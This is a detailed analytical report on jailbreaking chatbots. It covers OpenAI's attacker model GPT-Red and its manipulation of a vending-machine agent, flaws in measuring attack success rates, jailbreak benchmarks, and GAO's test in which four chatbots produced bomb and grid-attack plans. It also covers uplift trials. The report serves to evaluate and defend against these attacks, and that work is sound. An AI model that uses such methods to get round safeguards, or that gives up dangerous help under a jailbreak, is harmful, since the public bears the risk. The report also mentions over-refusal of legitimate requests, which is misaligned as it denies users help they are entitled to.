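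Jailbreaks may also be harder to train against, because it is harder to judge whether an answer gives harmful help than whether a file was forwarded. A defender trained to satisfy a poor judge may become evasive instead of safe. OpenAI has also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip.

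In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal, meaning refusal of legitimate requests, and found its normal capabilities unaffected. It published no over-refusal figures with that claim, so outsiders cannot check whether the extra resistance made the model less useful to legitimate users.

### Would a better attacker be dangerous in the wrong hands?

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red. The model's ability to attack other models is useful to the company, but it would also be useful to anyone who stole the model.

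In one trial, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office. The machine runs on an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that talks to customers and sets prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then let it attack the live system. GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The damage was trivial, but the attacks practised in the simulation also worked on the live system.

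When attacker models were new, Perez and colleagues pointed out that an outsider needs only one attack to succeed, while a developer has to defend against all of them. An outsider may also look for a kind of harm that the developer never thought to test, and an attack that works on one model often works on others. OpenAI found some evidence of this last problem when it replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks against earlier GPT-5 models that had not been part of the training. The attacks succeeded more often, in some cases nearly twice as often.

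Developers have advantages too. They can run as many tests as their computers allow, while a company can limit how many messages outside customers send. They also know how they trained the model and can inspect its internal workings. Perez and colleagues consider the most important advantage to be that developers can attack the model and fix the flaws they find before the public gets access.

GPT-Red depends heavily on some of these advantages. During training it often received the defender's full response, the probabilities the defender had assigned to the words in that response, and comments from judge models. A criminal attacking a commercial chatbot would have much less information, though one attacking an open-weight model could practise indefinitely.

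If GPT-Red leaked, it would probably do the least damage to GPT-5.6, which has already trained on its attacks. Companies whose models had never faced those attacks, and anyone still running an older model, would be more exposed. OpenAI therefore gets most of the protection from GPT-Red, while others bear much of the risk.

Criminals can get attacker models even if GPT-Red stays private. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that off-the-shelf reasoning models can act as attackers too. This strengthens the case for building a good attacker in-house, since a developer that doesn't will still face attackers built by others. A leak of GPT-Red would also add to the risk only to the extent that it is better than the models people can already use. For prompt injection, it appears to be substantially better, given how far it outperformed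 GPT-5.5 on hard tasks. OpenAI has published nothing from which to estimate the difference for jailbreaks.

As OpenAI trains its next attackers more heavily on jailbreaks, its chatbots might become better at resisting dangerous requests, an improvement that tests of GPT-5.6 did not find. But a stolen copy of one of these attackers would also be more useful than GPT-Red is now to someone who wants help with a weapon.

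## What does an attack success rate tell us?

An attack success rate depends on the models, the judge, the list of requests and the number of tries, and changing any of these can change the rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried an attack on three small open-weight models and measured a success rate of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another. Even when the judge is careful, a high rate is weak evidence that the answers would work if someone followed them.

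### How repeated tries raise the rate

When researchers count by task rather than by attempt, they usually count a task as a success if any attempt at it worked, so the rate rises as they allow more attempts.

Suppose each try has a 5% chance of working, and that tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 64%:

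$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

With 60 tries it is about 95%. Researchers could honestly report 5%, 64% or 95% for the same attack on the same chatbot.

Real tries aren't independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. In an extreme case, a chatbot might always answer one request in 20 and never answer the other 19. The attacker's success rate per attempt would also be 5%, but it would get answers to only 5% of the requests, whether it tried each one 20 times or 2,000. An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts because it learns from each refusal, but an attacker can also do worse if the company closes the account after too many failures.

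Measuring the effect of repeated tries is therefore safer than calculating it. Nguyen's team sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in their original wording and without a jailbreak. When the team sent each request once, none of its three judges found a harmful answer. The team then sent each request 100 times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers varied, and half of the requests received at least one answer that the most demanding judge counted as harmful.

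A chance of about 0.7% per try would be enough to produce that result if it were the same for every request. At that rate, someone who tried each of the 50 requests once would usually see no failures. A model can therefore look safe in a single round of testing and still comply with half the requests if someone keeps asking. Some of the 100 answers were incoherent, though, and from an informal reading the researchers put the figure nearer 42% than 50%.

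Differences in the number of tries can also make one attack look better than another when it isn't. On a second model, Vicuna, the researchers compared two attacks that had scored 64% and 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five answers per request, which meant fewer tries for the first attack and more for the second, the scores changed to 16% and 66%. The first attack also lost four of its five starting points, which may explain part of the reversal. A fair test would give every attack the same number of tries, and give an unaltered request that many too, to show how much the jailbreak itself adds.

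### How the choice of requests matters

Nguyen's team used only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points of the success rate. The requests came from a version of AdvBench, a commonly used list from 2023, after earlier researchers had removed duplicates. Three of the 50 are about making a bomb or other explosive device, and one is about making drugs at home. None is about money laundering, although several concern fraud, counterfeiting or insider trading. Three are about breaking into a government database, so that subject affects the overall rate as much as bombs do.

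The way researchers pick requests can also raise or lower the rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, first tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models. It kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, and from these it favoured the ones that most models had handled safely. This makes sense for a jailbreak test, because a jailbreak can only succeed on a request that the model would otherwise refuse. But Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the resulting requests are not a random sample of each kind of harm. The rates can't show how a chatbot would respond to the requests that criminals actually make.

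### When the judge is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges that are common in research. One checked only whether an answer lacked phrases typical of a refusal. Another was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3, instructed to rate how specific and convincing each answer was. The table shows the average scores of three of their attacks across the three target models.

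| Type of attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The 96.0% is easy to explain, because in 31 of the 50 answers to translated requests that the researchers looked at, the chatbot had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains neither a refusal nor any help. The results for fiction are harder to interpret, because the classifier found no successes where Qwen3 found many. The two judges may have been measuring different things, or one may have made more mistakes. To find out, people would have to label the answers independently, which the researchers had not done.

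When people have labelled some answers, researchers can estimate how far the judge's mistakes distort the rate. They usually report two measures of a judge's accuracy. Precision is the share of the answers flagged as harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of all the harmful answers that the judge flags. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

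$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

In the persona-modulation study of 2023, Shah and colleagues labelled 300 answers and found that their judge, GPT-4, had a precision of 91% and an F1 score of 76%. Rearranging the formula gives the recall:

$$R=\frac{F_1P}{2P-F_1}=\frac{0.76\times 0.91}{2\times 0.91-0.76}\approx 0.65$$

The true attack success rate may have been well above the published 42.48%. The judge flagged 822 of the 1,935 answers that GPT-4 gave under attack. If 91% of those were harmful, that is 748 answers. If those were only 65% of all the harmful answers, there were about 1,150 in total, or 59% of the 1,935.

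This estimate holds only if the judge was as accurate on answers to jailbreak prompts as it was on the 300 labelled answers. Those 300 included some answers that chatbots had given without a jailbreak, almost all of which would have been harmless. When harmful answers are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags, which lowers precision. Precision on the answers to jailbreak prompts alone may therefore have been higher than 91%, and recall may have differed too.

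MLCommons has published error rates for its judge that cannot hold for its own benchmark. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If *t* is the true share of unsafe answers, the share that such a judge flags is

$$0.836\,t+0.379\,(1-t)$$

If the judge wrongly flagged safe answers at the 37.9% rate measured on the labelled answers, it would flag at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every one were safe. But in the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the answers given under attack. It must have raised far fewer false alarms there than on the labelled answers, which came from only 15 requests and a partly different group of models. The published error rates therefore cannot be used to correct the 18.65% figure. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, and rely more on comparisons between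 models.

The more tries an attacker gets at a task, the more likely it is that a false alarm will be counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If an attacker gets 50 tries at each task and every answer is harmless, the judge will still record a success on about 39.5% of the tasks, assuming its mistakes are independent. A judge that seems accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for a test that counts a task as a success if any one of many tries is flagged.

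Human reviewers don't always agree either. Nine reviewers independently assessed 40 answers for MLCommons. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe overall, but only 0.63 on how much it would help someone carry out the harmful act. The second question matters more for estimating what a criminal could gain.

### Answers that sound harmful and answers that work

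A usable answer has to be correct and complete, with its steps in an order that works. An answer can sound harmful without meeting any of these conditions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that such answers were a major reason why papers often claimed success rates near 100%. They published a set of requests that call for specific harmful information, and an automated judge, StrongREJECT, that scores how useful the answers are.

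StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero. For any other answer, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how specific it is (*s*) and how convincing it is (*c*), then converts the two ratings to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. The rating excludes empty answers, such as a request translated back into English. But it does not include a fact-check, so a detailed and confident answer could score highly even if every step were wrong.

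Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge bomb instructions. They made models refuse questions that have known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on biology, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

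$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}$$

The researchers counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals did not affect the result. (In some tests they used a written instruction to refuse instead of training, but the calculation was the same.)

The researchers tested eight attacks, and the tax reached 92% in mathematics. In one test, an attacker model kept rewriting the request until the target answered. The target, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. It lost 91% of its accuracy under the attack, which would leave it solving about 8%. Some of the loss could occur because the attacker changes the question while rewriting the request, so the researchers also tested a version of the attack in which they told the attacker to change only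 the text around the question.

Other attacks largely preserved the model's accuracy, including retraining it to answer again and one attack that used only text. The model evidently still had the knowledge and skill, and the attacks that lowered its accuracy interfered with their use. Nikolić's team found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much accuracy the model lost, so the attack with the highest success rate may produce poor answers. Larger versions of Llama did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder mathematics problems did not consistently increase the loss.

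The researchers also tested a commercial model's own safety training. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, and kept those that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer. Two attacks that used an attacker model to rewrite the problems got answers more than 99% of the time. The attacks on Claude reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, a chatbot explained its reasoning in detail but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

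These results make it unsafe to assume that a jailbroken chatbot is as competent as usual. They don't show how much accuracy it would lose on chemistry or money laundering, where a partly wrong answer may still be useful. The models date from 2024. Someone determined to get a good answer could also choose an attack that reduces accuracy only a little.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tried to check harmful answers directly. Their system splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence that each step is correct and relevant. If the order of the steps matters, it also checks whether they could work in the order given. A language model then uses these results to score how usable the whole answer is.

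To test it, the researchers collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to mislead the user with harmful-looking text containing deliberate errors. A good judge should reject nearly all of them. A judge following StrongREJECT's method accepted 95.5%, a plain language-model judge accepted 57.8%, and the new system accepted 42.2%. However, the researchers assumed the answers were wrong because the models had chosen to mislead, and did not confirm that each one was.

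On 262 answers labelled by people, the new system did about as well as StrongREJECT, with 85.7% precision and 97.4% recall compared with StrongREJECT's 84.7% and 100%. The two differed more when the researchers took ordinary how-to instructions and put the steps in an order that could not work. The new system rejected 61.0% of the reordered instructions it had accepted in their original order, while StrongREJECT rejected only 1.5% of those it had accepted.

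Wu's team then used the system to recheck multi-step answers that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Successful answers rechecked | Rejected by the new system |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0.0% |

The samples are small, and when the system rejected an answer, contradicting the original label, no one independently checked which was right. The system can also wrongly accept instructions that are too vague to follow. In a separate check of 553 answers from the team's own test sets, another language model judged only 60.3% of the relevant answers detailed enough to be useful.

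The right standard depends on what the tester wants to know. A developer checking whether safety training works may want to count every answer the chatbot should have refused to give, even if the answer is wrong. For threats or hate speech, the text itself can do the harm, so there may be no instructions to verify. But a test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a drug will probably overstate the danger if it doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

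### What the main benchmarks count

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models or attacks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two of the best-known benchmarks for jailbreaks, date from 2024. Researchers still refer to them. Wu's team, for example, rechecked answers from JailbreakBench. MLCommons published version 1.0 of its own benchmark in October 2026.

| Benchmark | What counts as a success for the attacker | Who judges |
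|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | The chatbot appears to attempt the harmful task, even if the content is wrong | A classifier trained for the purpose |
| JailbreakBench | The answer is unsafe | A language model |
| MLCommons v1.0 | The answer treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives practical help with it | A group of language models, which MLCommons compared with human labels |

Because the definitions differ, a 40% success rate on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 40% on another. MLCommons comes closest to testing whether an answer would help someone, but it also tests whether the answer endorses the act, so an answer that approves of a crime and explains nothing can count as unsafe.

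The benchmarks also differ in what they make public. JailbreakBench publishes its requests and attacks so that others can repeat the tests. But a developer could train a model on that material and improve its score without making it much safer. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to prevent this, but lets approved researchers inspect them.

For version 1.0, MLCommons tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests, first in their original form and then as jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this 7.57-percentage-point difference the "resilience gap". The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the original requests. Those three may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge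 may also have misclassified their answers.

The average gap was 19.8 points in a 2025 version. MLCommons reported that in its earlier testing, all 39 models scored lower under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between versions, so the smaller gap in 2026 is not evidence that models have become safer.

MLCommons has no separate category for explosives, drugs or money laundering. The nearest of its 11 categories are these:

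| Category | Unsafe answers without a jailbreak | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |

Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons had the largest increases of any category. Models refused these requests most reliably when asked openly, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. The starting figures are less certain than they look because each category had only 24 requests, each put once to eight models. The 3.65% for weapons is seven answers out of 192.

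These figures also exclude much of what a person using a commercial chatbot would encounter. MLCommons tested no closed models, and each attack was a single message, so the results don't cover conversations in which an attacker adapts to the replies. The consortium plans to use a new judge, more human labels and a wider range of attacks in version 1.1, and to add closed models in later versions.

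The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. This accounts for repeated tries, since each one adds to the cost. But the leaderboard covers chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so it doesn't show what it would cost to get help with making methamphetamine or laundering money.

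## What have chatbots been induced to say about bombs, drugs and money laundering?

Testers have obtained bomb-making information from several chatbots, and in the most thorough test an expert judged that the device would have worked. There is much less evidence about drugs, and little about money laundering beyond one unchecked chatbot answer from 2023.

### How GAO tested four chatbots

GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, ran the most thorough test. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO published its findings on 18 November 2026 in a 61-page report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

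In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which they had identified from surveys and web traffic as the most widely used chatbots. The versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). The investigators used two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the power grid meant to cause economic harm. They ran four tests, with two chatbots randomly assigned to each scenario.

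GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users, without the companies' knowledge. They used GAO's own prompts, so the results show what people can get out of a chatbot, not what a jailbreak-generating model can. The products were tested with all their usual safeguards in place, whereas many laboratory tests examine the model alone.

All four chatbots refused some requests at first, but in less than 12 hours each gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO says its investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, and that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The 12-hour figure is therefore not an estimate of how long a beginner would need.

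GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques and the most sensitive instructions. It also concealed which chatbot gave which answers, so readers can't tell whether Claude, for example, faced the bombing scenario or the grid scenario.

### What the experts confirmed, and the errors they found

Investigators checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that his team showed the bomb instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. In a GAO video quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh said experts also confirmed that the grid attacks would have had an effect.

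This makes the GAO tests much stronger evidence than the 2023 studies, in which nobody checked whether the answers were correct. But an expert's opinion of written instructions is still weaker evidence than a physical test. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO altered some of its checks for safety and did not test every instruction. GAO was assessing whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and it said whether a real attack succeeded would also depend on other circumstances.

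GAO called the plans only "largely viable" because they contained mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and another plan overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target, according to the Associated Press's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). One plan also proposed a date that did not match a scheduled event.

Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some problems but that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning they had made nothing up. That may be true of the technical instructions, but not of the plans as a whole. FedScoop counted only two plans with exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that the bomb plans had them, so the mistaken date must have been in one of the bomb plans.

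The mistakes are not very reassuring. Anyone who visited the site could notice a misplaced road or a wall, as GAO's investigators did. The experts apparently found no mistakes in the instructions for explosives, where a beginner would have much more trouble spotting one.

### How much of each plan came from the chatbot?

MeriTalk reports that, by GAO's own account, investigators put the attack plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO's public summary, like most news reports, instead describes the chatbots as generating the plans.

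OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. GAO replied by pointing to further details in its methodology description and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Both claims can be true, because a chatbot may supply dangerous information without supplying a whole plan. The experts' verdict on a plan also does not show how much of it a less experienced user would have obtained.

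Walsh said that one company had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and sorted the results into three roughly equal groups: harmless answers, refusals, and replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop does not name the company, but it was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses. OpenAI said that three responses fell short of its policies.

If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses broke OpenAI's rules. The safeguards would look excellent by that measure, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. Walsh likewise said that the refusals almost showed off the company's safeguards, but that the safeguards had not worked in this case.

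OpenAI and GAO may also have been judging different things. A company that reviews answers one at a time can find nearly all of them acceptable, even when an investigator who reads them together finds that they add up to useful help. GAO was asking what a malicious user could end up with, so it makes more sense for GAO to judge the answers together.

### Safeguards that acted too late

Both chatbots in the bombing scenario first refused to give the information, then gave it. One chatbot in the grid scenario did the same when asked how to get materials, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Both grid chatbots later removed some of what they had told the investigators. GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

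One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. A late suspension or an edited chat history does little once the user has copied the answer. Suspending accounts might do more against someone who needed the chatbot for weeks, or if the company also alerted the police. Hassan has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

### The companies' replies

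All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology, including how it trains its models to refuse requests with a hidden criminal purpose.

SpaceXAI also said that it moderates some accounts differently, and that the paid US accounts GAO used pose a lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO may therefore have faced lighter checks than some users would. This does little to weaken the result, because an attacker in the United States could also pay for an account.

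OpenAI was the only company reported to have replied with test results. It sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered violations. GAO did not independently verify OpenAI's account.

Even if OpenAI's results are accurate, repeating old requests is an easy test to pass. The investigators chose those requests while talking to an older model, and would have tried something else if they had met a new refusal. The replay shows that the same conversation would probably no longer work, but the investigators might still succeed if they started again.

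Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. But it could not verify GAO's findings, and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic also criticised the design of the tests, and GAO agreed with several of its points. The tests covered one moment in time, there were too few of them for statistical significance, and they could not show which chatbot was safest. With one test per chatbot, success in all four says little about how often the investigators' approach would work. If it worked only three times in four, and the tests were independent, they would still have had about a 32% chance of succeeding every time:

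$$0.75^4\approx 0.32$$

Four successes show that the safeguards on all four products could fail, but not whether someone else who tried the same thing would usually succeed.

### The missing comparison with web search

Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not measured what its investigators could have done without a chatbot. Without that baseline, the tests can't show that the chatbots gave them an advantage. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

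That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, which says that the information was not new but that the chatbots could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO measured the hours but not the weeks or months, so the size of the time saving is an estimate, however plausible.

GAO could have measured it by giving the same scenarios to a second group of investigators with similar experience and only a search engine. The experts would then have assessed both groups' plans without knowing which was which. GAO's claim would have been well supported if the second group had needed three weeks, but if it had needed two days, the chatbots would have helped far less than the summary suggests.

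### Other tests involving weapons

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to see whether they would help with dangerous tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave Anthropic detailed information about explosives and about attacking sports venues, according to Reader.gr's *Πιλοτικό μοντέλο έδωσε συμβουλές για το «πώς μπορείς να βομβαρδίσεις έναν χώρο»*, a Greek report based on a Guardian article. The model began with general categories of attack and became specific when the tester asked for more.

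Anthropic's tests did not directly reflect what the public would encounter, because OpenAI's products have additional filters. Reader.gr's opening line, which describes the model as giving the instructions to "users", is therefore misleading. GAO's tests are better evidence about products on sale, though Anthropic's are more useful for judging what the model would do with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI said GPT-5, which it released after the tests, was substantially better at resisting malicious requests, according to Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, another account of the Guardian article. GAO's investigators later got usable information from a GPT-5 series model, but nobody outside the agency and the companies can say whether the information concerned bombs or the grid.

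NBC News reported in October 2025 that it had used a jailbreak to get instructions for explosives and other weapons from several OpenAI models.

Users don't always need a jailbreak to get harmful help from a chatbot. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got such help without one in tests in late 2025, and the MLCommons results described earlier also suggest that this is possible. A chatbot that answers dangerous questions from anyone who asks has a more basic problem than vulnerability to jailbreaks, and a test that uses only jailbreaks could miss it.

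Attack success rates also vary widely between chatbots, from 8% to 88% across the 15 models that the technology company Cisco tested in July 2026. An average would be a poor guide to any one model, and an attacker who can choose would pick one of the weakest. Cisco's tests concerned biological weapons, however, and developers have built some of their strongest safeguards specifically for biological threats. A model's result may therefore not predict how it would handle questions about conventional explosives.

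### Drug synthesis

In the same exchange of tests in 2025, GPT-4.1 described how to make two kinds of illegal drug, Reader.gr reports. Neither Greek account mentions a chemist checking the instructions. The only other example in the studies described so far is the methamphetamine answer from 2023, which nobody checked either. Outside experts assessed what the chatbots produced in the GAO tests, but there appears to be no comparable public test of drug instructions. The benchmark results described earlier can't substitute for one, because none of them reports requests about making drugs separately.

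Checking matters a great deal for drugs because synthesis takes several steps, and one serious mistake can ruin the result or injure the person doing it. Suppose a chatbot gets each step right 95% of the time and a procedure has ten steps. If the mistakes are independent, the whole procedure will be right only about 60% of the time:

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

A judge who looks for detail and confidence would probably count the other 40% as successful jailbreaks too. An experienced chemist might notice and correct the mistakes, but would need the chatbot's help less. The existing tests therefore show that some models have written about making drugs, but not whether the instructions would have worked.

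### Money laundering

The evidence is weakest for money laundering, even though it featured in 2023 headlines. The closest benchmark result is the MLCommons rate for non-violent crimes. That category covers many offences, so the rate for laundering alone could be much higher or lower.

Reports of real misuse include crimes committed for money. According to Liberal.gr, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that people had used Claude for large-scale extortion and to create ransomware, which they offered for sale at up to $1,200. North Koreans had also used it to apply fraudulently for jobs at international technology companies. The criminals may later need to launder the proceeds, but none of these reports describes a chatbot helping them do so.

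Tests are lacking probably in part because laundering causes no mass casualties, which are the main concern of many government and company testers. Chatbots' answers about laundering are also hard to judge. A general explanation of how criminals hide the source of money could come from a training course for bank staff, so it may be harmless. The advice becomes harmful when the chatbot adapts it to someone's actual money and the controls that person is trying to avoid.

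A useful test would therefore need a realistic case and a specialist in financial crime to assess the advice. The specialist would have to judge whether a bank would notice the transactions, which depends on systems that banks keep secret, so the verdict might be less certain than a bomb squad commander's opinion of a device.

The table compares GAO's tests with the two that produced instructions for making drugs.

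| Test | Subjects | Models | Who wrote the prompts | Who checked the answers | What was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, spring 2026 | Bombs and the power grid | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | GAO's investigators | A bomb squad commander and other experts, with site visits by investigators | The prompts, the bypass methods, sensitive instructions and which chatbot gave which answers |
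| Anthropic, summer 2025 | Explosives and two illegal drugs, among others | GPT-4.1 | A tester; the Greek reports do not specify whether this was a person or a model | The Greek reports mention no check | The Greek reports leave out the instructions |
| Shah and colleagues, 2023 | Methamphetamine, a bomb and money laundering | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a person editing | Nobody checked whether they were correct | The prompts |

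## How much does a chatbot's help add to a criminal's chances?

GAO had no comparison group, so its tests could not measure how much a chatbot's help adds to a criminal's chances. Researchers who have used comparison groups report that AI gives beginners modest help with difficult laboratory work and much more help with tasks they can finish on a computer. Most of this evidence comes from biology. Criminals have also used chatbots, but no attacker model appears in the published accounts of the cases below.

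### Two ways to state the same uplift

Uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

$$U=P(\text{success with the AI system})-P(\text{success without it})$$

Researchers often report the ratio of the two probabilities instead, which can mislead because the same ratio can mean a few more successful crimes or many more. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. If a chatbot raises that chance to 1.4%, about 14 people succeed instead of 10, which is 4 more. For an easier crime with a 20% chance of success, the same 1.4-fold increase raises the number from about 200 to 280, which is 80 more.

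A chatbot may also change how many people attempt a crime. If it made the crime look easier and 1,500 people tried instead of 1,000, there would be 15 successes instead of 10, even if each person's chance stayed at 1%. A trial would miss this effect because the researchers decide how many people take part.

### What should the comparison group have?

The comparison group should have internet access because almost any real criminal has it. If researchers gave that group nothing, they would credit the chatbot with everything a person could have found with a search engine. Other comparisons are also useful, but for different questions.

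| What the comparison group can use | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The internet without AI | The effect of AI as a whole |
| The internet and an existing open-weight model | The effect of adding one more model |
| The internet and the same chatbot with its safeguards working | The effect of jailbreaking that chatbot |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Beam gave people no more help with biology than a comparable open-weight model did, and concludes that Beam's contribution to the risk of biological weapons was immaterial. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether one more release adds danger. But if every developer compares its model with those already available, each can truthfully report almost no uplift, even if the models together have made beginners far more capable than they were with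 the internet alone.

To measure the effect of a jailbreak-generating model, researchers would have to give the comparison group both ordinary access to the chatbot and open-weight models, because a criminal could use either without a jailbreak.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, come closest to directly testing how much a chatbot's help adds in physical work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

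One group in the trial could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safeguard classifiers turned off. That group didn't need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, so the trial comes closer to measuring the help a successful jailbreak would provide than the help an ordinary customer would get.

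The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. If AI made success a third more likely, one would expect about seven successes in the AI group and five in the other, a difference that a trial of this size can't distinguish from luck. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

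The results for individual tasks look better for AI. On one task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers divided four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Their statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

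The model that produced the 1.42 estimate gave an increase of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would therefore be wrong, since it would give almost a threefold increase for three tasks.

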